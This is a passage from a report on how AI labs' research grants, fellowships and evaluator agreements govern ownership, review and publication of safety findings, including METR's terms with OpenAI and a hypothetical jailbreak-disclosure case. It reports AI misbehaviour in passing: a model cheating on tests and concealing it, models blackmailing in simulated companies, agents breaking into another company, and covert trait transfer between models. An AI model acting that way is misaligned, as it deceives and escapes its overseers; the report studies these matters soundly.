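The customer's rights have limits too. OpenAI bars customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products, except for models that mainly sort or classify data and that the customer doesn't distribute or sell access to. If the student trained her cover-up detector on answers from an OpenAI model, it would fit the exception as long as she kept it private. Her paper could still describe the detector, but other researchers couldn't test the original. If she posted the weights online, she would have to argue that the detector doesn't compete with anything OpenAI offers. Anthropic also bans the use of its services to train competing models.

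OpenAI's *Service terms* warn that code generated by its models may be subject to other people's licences, and they forbid customers to redistribute software downloaded from OpenAI unless an open-source licence allows it. They also exclude ChatGPT's spoken answers from the outputs that OpenAI assigns to users and forbid sharing them as standalone audio. A team with a teen development grant that studied voice conversations with ChatGPT could probably publish its analysis, but not recordings of ChatGPT's answers.

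### Names and acknowledgements

A publicity clause governs when one party may use the other's name. If worded broadly, it can cover a paper's title or acknowledgements.

Under the cybersecurity terms, OpenAI may use a grantee's name, project title, website and a short project description in its promotional materials. Without OpenAI's written approval, grantees may use its "name, logo, or any other trademarks" only to say that they won an award. On a strict reading, a grantee would need approval to publish a paper with "OpenAI" in the title. The phrase "other trademarks" suggests a narrower aim, such as keeping the company's logo off a grantee's product. The terms also don't list this clause among those that continue after the program ends, although the list isn't exhaustive.

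Anthropic claims much broader rights in its AI for Science rules. It may use researchers' names, biographical details, photographs, voices and likenesses in advertising anywhere in the world, forever, without paying or notifying them. The applicant grants this permission on behalf of the whole team, so a junior researcher could appear in an advertisement because a professor applied. The permission would remain in force even if the team later published a paper criticising Claude.

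OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids either party to make "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission each time. This doesn't prevent a researcher from reporting how a model behaved, but read literally, it covers a line thanking OpenAI for free credits, which many journals would expect as a funding disclosure. OpenAI's policy welcoming research publications is part of the same contract, but the other parts override it if they conflict. OpenAI is unlikely to object to a line of thanks, and a careful recipient can ask for permission when requesting the credits.

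Anthropic's current customer terms let it name customers publicly unless they opt out, and the publicity clause doesn't restrict what customers say about Anthropic. Its earlier terms for customers who used Claude through Google's cloud service were stricter. Neither side could make public statements about the customer's use without the other's permission (Anthropic, 2024). Taken literally, that rule applied to any paper reporting experiments run on Claude through that service.

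### Duties to share findings or report flaws

Neither company's researcher access page requires recipients to publish or to send in their results. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about compliance with its usage policy. Anthropic could use this to ask a researcher to explain a suspicious experiment, but the requirement is much narrower than a duty to hand over the findings. OpenAI suggests that recipients who want more credits describe their progress in a new application, which gives them a reason to report but doesn't require it.

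OpenAI tells applicants for credits to read its *Sharing & publication policy*, where it asks researchers who notice safety or security issues with the API to report them "immediately" through its vulnerability disclosure program. This is only a request, and OpenAI doesn't tell researchers there to hold back a paper until it has fixed the problem. In a jailbreak study, however, the issue may be the main finding, in which case a researcher who complied would be sharing it with OpenAI well before the paper was ready.

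In its policy on cataloguing software vulnerabilities, OpenAI offers to credit people who report them, by name or alias, in its public advisories. On its bug bounty page, OpenAI says it may reward academic research on model safety in "very limited cases", and it invites researchers to submit papers for consideration. Anthropic's researcher access page has no comparable request to report flaws, but it refers jailbreak researchers to a separate bounty program that they have to apply to join.

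### The posted terms compared

| Program | Who owns what | What the lab may use | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program | Applicants keep the intellectual property in their proposals | Name, project title, website and a short description, for promotion | Who owns the results; any licence to use them |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Under the customer terms, the customer owns the model's answers | Interview transcripts; aggregated findings about participants; names, photographs and voices in advertising | Who owns papers, datasets and inventions |
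| OpenAI teen development grants | Not stated | Gets an interim update and a final report, with no licence specified | Ownership, confidentiality and publicity, which later documents may cover |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Under the customer terms, the customer owns the model's answers | Feedback; the customer's name, unless it opts out; inputs and outputs from Covered Models, for safety review | Who owns the finished research; any duty to share findings |
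| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Under the Services Agreement, the customer owns the model's answers | Feedback; inputs and outputs, to run the service, enforce its policies and prevent abuse | Who owns the finished research; any duty to share findings, apart from the request to report flaws |

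## Can a lab review, delay or stop a paper before it appears?

A lab can stop a paper if the author has signed a contract that allows it, and can delay one through an employee who is helping to write it. The strongest documented control is over work on unreleased models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do on their own, disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. No public document gives a lab the same power over papers from the Fast Grants, the two safety fellowships, the AI Safety Fund or the Alignment Project. But most of those programs' contracts aren't public, and a fellow's mentor probably needs the lab's permission to co-author a paper.

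### What universities let a sponsor do

When a company funds university research under a contract, it normally gets a short period to read each manuscript before the authors submit it. The company looks for confidential information it gave the researchers and for inventions worth patenting before the paper reveals them. It can comment on the findings but can't veto the paper. UIDP, an association of universities and companies that do research together, describes such a review period as general practice. Universities insist on open publication partly for the sake of students, whose theses mark their entry into the profession.

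Stanford's *Openness in Research*, the University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* and Arizona State University's publication policy each state how long a sponsor may delay a paper.

| University | For the sponsor to read and comment | For patents |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days |
| Oregon | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days |
| Arizona State | Up to 30 days | Up to 90 days |

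Oregon caps the total at 90 days when both delays apply, and it refuses any clause that gives a sponsor "veto or censorship authority". Stanford allows a delay only if there is no reason, at the start of the project, to expect the sponsor to try to suppress the results. Its checklist for new agreements covers whether the sponsor could review papers for anything besides patents and the sponsor's own confidential information. At Arizona State, if the sponsor finds confidential information in a manuscript, the university removes it and the rest can be published.

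These limits depend on a narrow definition of confidential information. If a contract counts the researchers' own results as the company's confidential information, the company can use a 30-day check for secrets to block the paper. Oregon avoids this by limiting the check to the sponsor's "proprietary data".

Even 90 days is a long time in AI. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 104 days later, on 19 November. If a sponsor had held a paper on GPT-5 for 90 days from 7 August, the paper would have appeared only two weeks before the evaluation of the newer model.

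University policies protect few people in these programs. They don't protect fellows employed by a talent partner or companies with AI Safety Fund grants. Professors with Fast Grants mostly received gifts, which come with no sponsor review anyway.

### Why a veto is risky for an American university

American universities also have a legal reason to refuse vetoes. The US Export Administration Regulations restrict sharing some technology and software with foreign countries, and with foreign nationals inside the United States. Without an exemption for "fundamental research", a university with many foreign students would need to check these rules constantly.

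The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology or software that comes out of such research is exempt from export controls if the researchers intend to publish it, and they count as intending to publish only to the extent that they are free to do so.

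Under the regulation, a company can review a manuscript without ending the exemption if it does so "solely" for one of two purposes. It can check that publication won't compromise patent rights, as long as any delay is temporary, or that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information the company supplied.

Suppose a lab funds a university team and gives it confidential notes on how the lab trained a model. The team's work would still be fundamental research if the lab kept the right to remove passages taken from those notes before the paper appeared. If the lab could also remove the failure rate the team measured, the fundamental research exemption would probably no longer cover that result, because the lab didn't supply it.

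OpenAI's economics program is harder to classify. Its review is meant to ensure "appropriate context," among other things. The exemption is probably safe if OpenAI can only comment, because the researchers remain free to publish. But if OpenAI can require changes, the review goes beyond the two permitted purposes.

Losing the exemption doesn't make the paper illegal, and many kinds of technology need no export licence for most countries even when the regulations apply. The exemption returns once the restrictions expire or the sponsor lifts them. But the university would have to work out which results the rules control and which students may see them, and ASU warns of "substantial administrative effort" and possible penalties.

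A professor or student can cause this problem without the university knowing. The regulation covers restrictions accepted by "the researchers" as well as by the university. The separate US rules on weapons technology, which Berkeley Lab quotes in its guidance, likewise do not exempt research if "the University or its researchers" accept restrictions on publication. A student who accepts Thinking Machines Lab's terms, which give the company the right to approve papers that use its materials, could therefore endanger the exemption for that project, and the university's contract office might never see those terms.

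### When the mentor works for the lab

A fellow's mentor usually becomes a co-author and, as a lab employee, would normally need the lab's permission to publish. This gives the lab a way to review the paper even if the fellow's contract doesn't require review. Conferences and journals generally expect every listed author to approve a submission, so the paper can't properly list the mentor until the lab clears it.

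The review process at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly has to be inferred. Neither company seems to have published its rules for clearing employees' papers, and no fellow's or mentor's account of the process has turned up. A company whose communications and legal teams check METR's reports probably checks its own employees' papers too, but it is unclear who gives permission, how long it takes and whether anyone can appeal.

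The best-known clearance dispute took place at Google in 2020 and did not involve a fellowship. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had written a paper with Google colleagues and University of Washington academics on the risks of large language models. Google asked them to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the company required two weeks to review outside submissions and had received this one a day before the deadline. Gebru left Google over the dispute, and the two sides still disagree on whether she resigned.

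The paper still appeared in March 2021, with the Washington academics and Gebru among its authors. Google's rules applied to its employees but not to co-authors who worked elsewhere. A fellow is in a weaker position than those academics because the lab pays for the fellowship, may have restricted publication in the contract and may soon decide whether to offer the fellow a job.

A fellow whose mentor can't get permission could try to publish alone. That would mean removing the mentor's name and probably any text or code the mentor wrote, which in a close collaboration could be half the project. In Britain, the rules on joint works might force the fellow to rewrite the shared parts completely.

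Delay may be a more common problem than refusal. Anthropic's fellowships last four months, so a fellow who finishes a draft in the final weeks and waits a month for clearance will be revising it without pay. Delay could also keep an unwelcome paper from being published without anyone rejecting it, because the fellow takes another job and the mentor moves on to other projects.

Anthropic's record suggests that its clearance process, whatever it involves, rarely blocks fellows' work. Most past fellows have published, and the study in which models used blackmail inside simulated companies included Anthropic's own models. The record doesn't show whether Anthropic softened or delayed any papers, or how many of the unpublished projects it stopped.

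The Fast Grants carried much less of this risk because OpenAI did not assign mentors to grantees. But if a grantee's conversations with OpenAI's researchers had led to a joint paper, it would have needed the same clearance as a fellow's.

### Access to unreleased models

A lab has the strongest reason to check a paper when its author has seen confidential information, so outsiders who test unreleased models accept more control over what they publish than most grantees do. Some of the testers' terms are public.

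OpenAI's Red Teaming Network pays outside experts to look for flaws in the company's models. In its call for members, OpenAI (2023) wrote that they work under a non-disclosure agreement and that projects may "remain confidential for an indefinite period". Members may work as little as five hours a year, and membership alone doesn't restrict their other research.

OpenAI pointed out that it had published many red teaming findings itself, in blog posts and in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* lists the format of testers' final reports among the things to settle when designing a campaign. An expert who finds a serious flaw under these terms would thus report it to OpenAI in an agreed format, and OpenAI would decide whether to make it public.

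Unusually, METR doesn't accept payment for evaluations, but labs give it early access and free use of their models. OpenAI's right to review METR's reports came with that access, so an evaluator can be subject to a lab's review even if it takes no money from the lab.

METR described its terms with OpenAI in nearly identical words in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the posts. There was an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR could freely publish the parts that depended only on what had since become public.

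OpenAI had the right to approve part of each report and had informally agreed not to use that right against METR's conclusions. The communications team's involvement is a reason for some suspicion, since lawyers and engineers ordinarily check for trade secrets. METR wrote that it changed no conclusions or tone because of the review. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluations as formal oversight.

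When a reader asked about METR's GPT-5 report of August 2025, Lucas Sato, who works there, listed three kinds of redaction from the review: details of a checklist of assurances that OpenAI had given, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He wrote that none of them affected the conclusions.

Redactions can still make a conclusion harder to check. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR estimated the longest software task that OpenAI's models might complete half the time by April 2026. It calculated 13 hours and 25 minutes and set a cautious upper limit of 20 hours. For this limit, the table of supporting assurances lists only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to the assumptions. The limit may well be right, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

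OpenAI's review was quick by university standards. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version on 14 November and published the report on the 19th. A lab has a reason to hurry when it wants an outside evaluation to appear around a launch, but not when a paper would only embarrass it.

OpenAI also allowed METR to publish criticism. In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR wrote that it had caught the model cheating on tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and that the model had concealed misbehaviour. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't use its approval right to remove every unflattering result, though outsiders might not learn of a report it had blocked.

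METR negotiated better terms for a broader study in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

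The companies kept other ways to influence the result. Each could redact or anonymise facts about itself, and METR mentioned these changes only where it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company had approved some of its non-public information for inclusion, it could also leave the study without public notice. That option could protect a company better than a veto, since a company that disliked its private report could have left without outsiders knowing it had taken part.

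By its own account, METR also sometimes chose to leave out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Many careful authors would drop a weak claim anyway, but METR deserves credit for admitting that the relationships affected its judgment. A researcher who hopes for another grant or a job at the lab may make similar choices without saying so.

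Two other publications suggest that outside researchers can criticize a lab that gives them access. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk, although Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on six days of work at OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can use this kind of statement to judge whether to worry about missing information without seeing it.

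Confidentiality also changes how evaluators work before anyone reviews a draft. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. A researcher who thought a redaction was unjustified would have few colleagues to consult.

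Fellows work mostly or wholly outside the labs' internal systems, so they have much less to keep secret. If OpenAI used METR's terms for its fellows, it could block only conclusions that depended on non-public information, and almost every fellow would be free to publish. But if a fellowship contract covers all the fellow's results, a fellow who has seen nothing confidential has less freedom to publish than METR had after testing an unreleased model.

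### Who decides about dangerous findings

A hazard check assesses whether a paper would help someone cause harm. Confidentiality terms can't replace this check, because a researcher can discover something dangerous using only public tools. The lab that built the model often knows best whether a flaw is exploitable and how long a fix will take. But it also has the most to lose from publicity, so it matters whether the lab makes the decision or only gives advice.

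| Program or study | Who decides whether to release a dangerous finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | The researcher | Public pages; template agreement not seen |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Not stated; probably the fellow and mentor, subject to Anthropic's clearance | Inference |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not stated | Contract not seen |
| AI Safety Fund | The applicant proposes any limits; an unnamed reviewer checked one earlier grantee's dataset | Calls and progress updates; grant agreement not seen |
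| Alignment Project, paid by DSIT | The grantee, with advice from a research sponsor | Posted agreement and answers to applicants |
| Alignment Project, paid by a partner | Decided case by case | Answers to applicants |
| Forum and Sentinel Bio laboratory study | A board of outside experts | Forum announcement |
| OpenAI Red Teaming Network | OpenAI, for work under a non-disclosure agreement | Call for members |

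The outside board suits a result that is both dangerous and embarrassing, but it would be slow and expensive for an ordinary paper.

Authors can usually publish how often an attack succeeds and describe it in general terms, while leaving out the text that makes it work. This makes the result harder for other researchers to reproduce, but governments and customers still learn that the flaw exists. A lab that asks authors to remove more, such as the success rate, is probably protecting something other than public safety.

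### One flaw under four sets of terms

In a hypothetical case, a researcher using only the public API finds a passage of text that makes a released model answer almost any forbidden request, including requests for help with weapons. The passage works nine times out of ten. She wants to publish it, along with its success rate and an explanation of why it works.

Each step below is marked "documented" if a public document states it, "inferred" if it follows from documents or ordinary practice, and "unknown" if the answer isn't public.

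First, suppose she is a professor with a Fast Grant, which OpenAI paid to her university as a gift. The model is OpenAI's.

1. OpenAI asks her to report the flaw immediately, as it asks all API users, but doesn't tell her to delay the paper (documented).
2. She owes OpenAI a brief progress email every quarter and can leave the flaw out of it (inferred).
3. She doesn't have to send OpenAI the manuscript before she submits it (inferred, because gifts normally carry no such condition).
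4. She posts the paper. OpenAI has reserved the right to take "appropriate actions" to protect users from papers on security or misuse (documented).
5. Whether OpenAI would ask her to remove the passage or close her account is unknown.

OpenAI's leverage here comes from her API account, not the grant. Losing the account could stop her testing the next model, but it wouldn't remove the paper. A careful professor would probably report the flaw first and give OpenAI reasonable time to fix it. Security researchers often allow about 90 days, although a flaw in a model's behaviour can be harder to fix than an ordinary software bug.

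Now suppose she is an Anthropic fellow, and the flaw is in Claude.

1. Her mentor learns about it within days (inferred, because the first cohort had weekly research meetings).
2. The mentor alerts the staff responsible for Claude's safeguards, and they start work on a fix (inferred).
3. The two of them write the paper, and the mentor asks Anthropic for permission to publish (inferred).
4. Who gives that permission, what they check and how long they can take are unknown.
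5. If Anthropic refuses, whether she can publish without her mentor depends on her contract (unknown).

Anthropic would learn of the flaw sooner than a funder in the other three versions, which would be good for Claude's users. It would also have the most influence over the paper. The paper would most likely appear after the fix, without the working passage, since Anthropic has published unfavourable findings about its own models before. If publication took six months, she would struggle to tell whether Anthropic was still working on the fix or hoping to avoid the publicity.

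A researcher at a small research company might use an AI Safety Fund grant to study a model made by Google, one of the fund's donors.

1. She follows the protocol for security-sensitive findings that her company had to include in its application (documented).
2. The protocol can provide for telling Google first, but the fund's calls neither require this nor set a waiting period (documented).
3. Whether the grant agreement obliges her to follow the protocol, or to show the Frontier Model Forum a draft, is unknown.
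4. Whether the labs' representatives on the Forum's board would see that draft is also unknown.
5. Google can't enforce the grant agreement against her unless it is a party to it or the agreement gives it rights (inferred).
6. The Forum might want an information hazard review before release, as happened with an earlier grantee's dataset (inferred). Who would carry it out is unknown.

The main uncertainty is whether the Forum's staff share drafts with the board. If they do, Google's representative could learn about the paper from the Forum, even if the researcher's contract doesn't mention Google. If they don't, Google has no more control than it would over any outside researcher.

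Finally, suppose the British government pays her university through the Alignment Project. The model is OpenAI's, and OpenAI is one of the project's backers.

1. She tells the department about the flaw in her monthly report and discusses it on a call with her research sponsor (inferred, because the agreement requires the reports and UK AISI says the calls are typical).
2. The department could warn OpenAI, because the agreement expressly imposes secrecy only on the grantee (inferred).
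3. Nothing in the agreement requires her to submit the manuscript (documented).
4. The university owns the result and can publish it without consent (inferred from the paragraphs on ownership and confidentiality).
5. UK AISI has advised grantees to check with their sponsor if they expect to publish (documented). The sponsor can ask her to wait but can't order her to (inferred).
6. She publishes the paper and acknowledges the department's support (documented).

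If a partner paid the university instead, the answers at steps 3 and 4 would be unknown.

In all four versions, the researcher found the flaw in a model that anyone could use. If she had found it before release as a member of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, the non-disclosure agreement would probably have covered both the passage and the success rate. OpenAI could have fixed the flaw with or without describing it in a system card, and she would have needed its permission to publish her own account.

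## How much of the funded work has been published, and does the funder's interest show in it?

Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship. The other programs don't seem to have released a comparable figure, and tracing their papers gives only a minimum count. Some published work contains serious findings about the funders' own models, so the labs have not suppressed every unflattering result. Research on drug trials and on the AI field suggests that a funder's interest is more likely to affect which questions researchers study and how they frame the answers. Outsiders can't test this properly for safety research because they have no list of the projects that ended without a paper.

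### Anthropic's publication figures

Anthropic has given two publication rates, for different groups of fellows. The higher one, 80%, was for the first cohort. It was public by 11 December 2025, when Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Expands AI Fellowship* (2025) reported Anthropic's X post giving the figure. The wording has since changed several times.

| Source | Fellows with papers | Fellows with jobs at Anthropic |
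|---|---|---|
| X post, December 2025, relayed by Blockchain.News | 80% of the first cohort published a paper | 40% of the first cohort joined full-time |
| Anthropic job posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts | Over 80% "in our previous cohorts" produced papers | Over 40% in previous cohorts received a full-time offer |
| Rumage, June 2026 | More than 80% of the first cohort produced papers | 25 to 50% in previous cohorts received an offer |
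| University of Chicago listing, mid-2026 | Over 80% "in one of our earlier cohorts" produced papers | Not given |
| Anthropic announcement for the January 2027 cohort | Over 65% of all fellows have published work | Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined full-time |

The plural "previous cohorts" in the job posting was probably an overstatement. Applications closed on 12 January 2026, while the October 2025 cohort was still working, so probably only the first cohort had a final result to report. "One of our earlier cohorts" is more accurate, and it also hints that Anthropic could no longer claim 80% for the others.

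Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 fellows in the first cohort and does not seem to have said how many took part. If it kept to the plan, 80% is 8 to 12 people, and one more or one fewer paper would have changed the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

The lower figure is much more informative because it covers more than 200 fellows, of whom more than 130 have published something. If exactly 130 of 200 fellows have published, including 12 of the 15 in the first cohort, then 118 of the other 185 have, or about 64%. Later cohorts have therefore published less often than the first, at least so far.

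The newer rate is most likely lower because some fellows have not had time to publish. Anthropic counts everyone who has "participated" since early 2025, which may include fellows who are still working on their projects. Someone who started in July 2026 would not finish until about November. The program has also grown to include work that is less suited to a paper, such as building training environments. However, "published work" is a looser test than "produced papers", since a blog post or a software release could count, and this would raise the newer rate.

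If the total is close to 200, up to about 70 fellows have published nothing from their fellowship. Anthropic does not say how many of them are still writing, gave up on a project that failed, or finished a paper that the company or a mentor held back. The job posting's phrase "produced papers" would also cover a paper that stayed inside the company. A publication rate for each cohort, measured a year after it ended, would separate papers that are slow to appear from those that never will. Anthropic presumably has the data to calculate it.

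The rate also counts fellows rather than papers. Several fellows can share a paper, so 130 published fellows might have produced far fewer than 130 papers.

### Work that Anthropic names

Anthropic's latest announcement names six published projects: TASTE, SLEIGHT-bench, Petri, model spec midtraining, subliminal learning and open-source circuits. It describes several others, including the study of blackmail in simulated companies, and refers readers to the company's Alignment Science Blog for a full list. It doesn't give each project's cohort, so readers can't check the percentages against the list.

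At least one project on the page appears to be older than the program. Anthropic credits "an Anthropic fellow" with the method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues posted that work, *Rapid Response*, in November 2024, but Anthropic didn't plan to bring in its first cohort until mid-March 2025. The researcher may have worked with Anthropic under an earlier arrangement, like those the company cited when it launched the fellowship. Counting such projects would slightly overstate the program's output.

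*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the teacher was misaligned, having learned to give harmful answers, the student gave such answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, even though the researchers had filtered the numbers for suspicious content.

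This result matters to any company that trains new models on the output of old ones, including Anthropic. But the main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, so they showed failures in a competitor's products. The choice may have been practical, since OpenAI let outside customers fine-tune those models. One of the project's mentors, Owain Evans, leads a research group outside Anthropic, so not all the senior people involved were Anthropic employees.

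The circuit-tracing tool likewise worked at release on small downloadable models from Google and Meta. Publishing it revealed little that Anthropic keeps secret. Outsiders can run it without Anthropic's permission, which makes a tool like this the easiest of the fellows' outputs to judge.

### Papers that acknowledge the Fast Grants

A web search for preprints whose acknowledgements name OpenAI's Superalignment grants turned up three papers, all from June or July 2024.

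| Paper | Who acknowledges the grant |
|---|---|
| *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) | Two authors, Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda |
| *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) | One author, who names a Fast Grant research fellowship |
| *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) | One author |

The true number of papers is at least three and probably much higher. The search could find a paper only if it named the grant in text that a search engine had indexed. It would miss a paper that thanked OpenAI in general terms, appeared only in a journal, or left out its funding. OpenAI meant to pay its first grantees around April 2024, and a one-year project would produce most of its papers in 2025 or later, but the search found none from those years.

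The early dates also mean the grant can't have paid for much of this research. A paper posted in June 2024 could have had at most about two months of grant funding. These acknowledgements record support for a person and show little about who paid for the experiments.

Acknowledgements can differ even between papers by the same author. Xiangyu Qi also co-wrote *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, which appeared in the same month as the paper on token depth. Its acknowledgements list his Princeton fellowship but no Superalignment grant. He may have used the grant for only one project, or his co-authors may have used an older list of funders. Either way, counting acknowledgements would count only one of the two papers as funded by OpenAI.

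*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* reports a negative result. The researchers optimised images to make one model drop its safeguards, then tried the images on others. Across more than 40 downloadable models that can process both images and text, the images almost never worked on a model they had not been optimised against. OpenAI expected grantees to publish their results whether or not a method worked, and in this case a grantee published a negative one.

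Anthropic gave money to two other authors on that paper, and when it launched the fellowship it listed the work, under an earlier title, among its collaborations with outside researchers. Two labs can each count the paper as one their support made possible, so adding up the totals from different programs would count it twice.

The acknowledgement also confirms that OpenAI awarded at least one of the student fellowships, which its tax return does not list separately. The author's initials and his thanks to Stanford's data science program match those in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, so two of the three papers come from the same student.

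University announcements add a few details. The University of Virginia named Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science, as the recipient of the $200,000 listed on the tax return. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) announced an award to its engineering department. OpenAI's nonprofit reported no grants abroad in 2024, so either it paid Oxford later or someone else paid. Oxford's award may account for part of the $5.1 million missing from the return.

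Oxford also put the acceptance rate below 2%. With at least 14 institutions among the winners, OpenAI must have had more than 700 applications.

### The AI Safety Fund and the newer programs

The AI Safety Fund promised to post research outcomes on its website and to announce its first grantees there in July 2024, but only an unofficial copy of the site remains. The Frontier Model Forum's site does not seem to have a complete list of results.

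Two of the 12 first-round grants can be matched to a specific product in the Forum's updates:

1. SecureBio's virology benchmark has a public paper, although the dataset is restricted. Götting and colleagues posted the paper in April 2025 as *Virology Capabilities Test*.
2. Nemesys Insights' prompts on bacterial threats were still waiting for a hazard review at the last report.

That makes one public paper, one unfinished release and ten grants without a traced result. Some of the ten have probably led to publications whose titles don't mention the fund, so the count reflects the Forum's record-keeping more than the grantees' output. The Forum tells applicants it values open access, so it could at least post a page of links to the work it funds.

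The second round is too recent to judge. The Frontier Model Forum announced the 11 grantees in December 2025, and projects could last up to a year.

The Alignment Project is also new. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, its 60 grants went to teams in eight countries, and papers from them should start to appear in quantity over the next year. OpenAI's safety fellows began only three weeks ago.

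### Sponsors and results in medicine

Medicine has better evidence on sponsors' influence because outsiders can sometimes see a study's plan, its contract terms and its results. Ethics committees keep trial protocols, which set out in advance how a trial will be run, and many protocols describe who may publish the results.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda et al., 2016) used such archives to compare the terms with the papers. It covered randomized trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of 647 protocols, 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of these (86%), the company had a right to review or disapprove manuscripts. Only 39 placed no constraint on publication, and the other 24 referred to separate documents that Kasenda and colleagues couldn't get.

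They then looked at the 268 published trials whose agreements they could read. In 197 of them, almost three quarters, the journal article didn't mention the agreement. Some of the other articles described publication rights incorrectly. In 25 articles, the wording suggested that the researchers had faced no constraints, but 18 of the matching protocols contained some.

The 86% combines review rights and approval rights, and the study didn't show how often companies used either. Its most useful finding for AI is that what an author discloses about independence is a poor substitute for the contract.

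Safety papers contain similar statements. *After the Award* (2026) studies academic access to frontier models, and its author has access through one of the programs studied. The paper states that the provider had no role in the design, analysis, writing or decision to release the work. Nothing suggests that this is untrue, and it is more informative than the usual formula, also used in the paper on image jailbreaks, that a paper doesn't reflect its funders' views. That formula protects the funder from association with the findings, but readers can't learn from it whether the funder saw a draft.

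A second body of research compares the results of sponsored and independent studies. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers on drug and medical device studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a conclusion that favoured the sponsor. The estimate for harms was too uncertain to show a difference.

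The sponsored studies didn't look worse on the standard checks of trial quality, and they did better on one of them, keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers suspected that bias enters through choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing a drug with a weak rival or reporting only some outcomes.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) showed how many trial results can go unpublished. American regulators held records of 74 antidepressant trials and judged 38 of them positive, of which 37 were published as such. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. As a result, almost every trial in the journals appeared to have succeeded.

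### How far the comparison goes

A lab that funds AI safety research has different incentives from a drug company that funds a trial. The drug company needs a favourable result to sell its product, while the lab is usually paying people to find faults and can use what they find to fix the model. The lab may even gain from publishing the faults, because a company that reports its own failures looks responsible.

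This makes it hard to define a favourable result. A paper showing that a model can break into blockchain contracts reveals a danger but also advertises the model's skill. The Cochrane reviewers could ask whether a study favoured the sponsor's drug, but for many safety papers, two careful readers would disagree about whether the result favours the funder.

Replication is also much easier than it is for a clinical trial. A graduate student can rerun many tests on a released model in an afternoon, while repeating a trial with hundreds of patients is expensive for anyone outside the company. A lab that distorted a result on a public model would risk being corrected quickly. This protection is weaker for research on models that a company has since withdrawn, and it doesn't exist for unreleased ones.

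The findings on missing studies and framing carry over better, because they don't depend on the type of product. AI has nothing like an ethics committee's archive or a regulator's file of trials, so an outsider can't compare what fellows set out to do with what they published. The kind of loss Turner and colleagues found could therefore go unnoticed in these programs. The DSIT agreements are the closest equivalent, because each incorporates the original application and a journalist could ask for it.

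Researchers could also use the Alignment Project to test for funder influence. UK AISI shortlisted 41 applications that it didn't fund, and in a few years someone could check whether the funded teams studied different questions or reached different conclusions than those applicants did. Nobody appears to have planned such a study.

### Company money in AI research

Most studies of industry influence on AI research have measured how common company ties are. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla looked at tenure-track AI professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies. They argued that these companies, like tobacco companies, can use such funding to improve their image and influence which questions academics ask.

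The tobacco comparison is the weakest part of the argument. Tobacco companies funded research to cast doubt on a danger that their own scientists had recognised, and the paper doesn't show that technology companies did the same. We also can't infer much about a particular paper from a professor's past grant. But the survey did show that few AI academics had no ties to technology companies.

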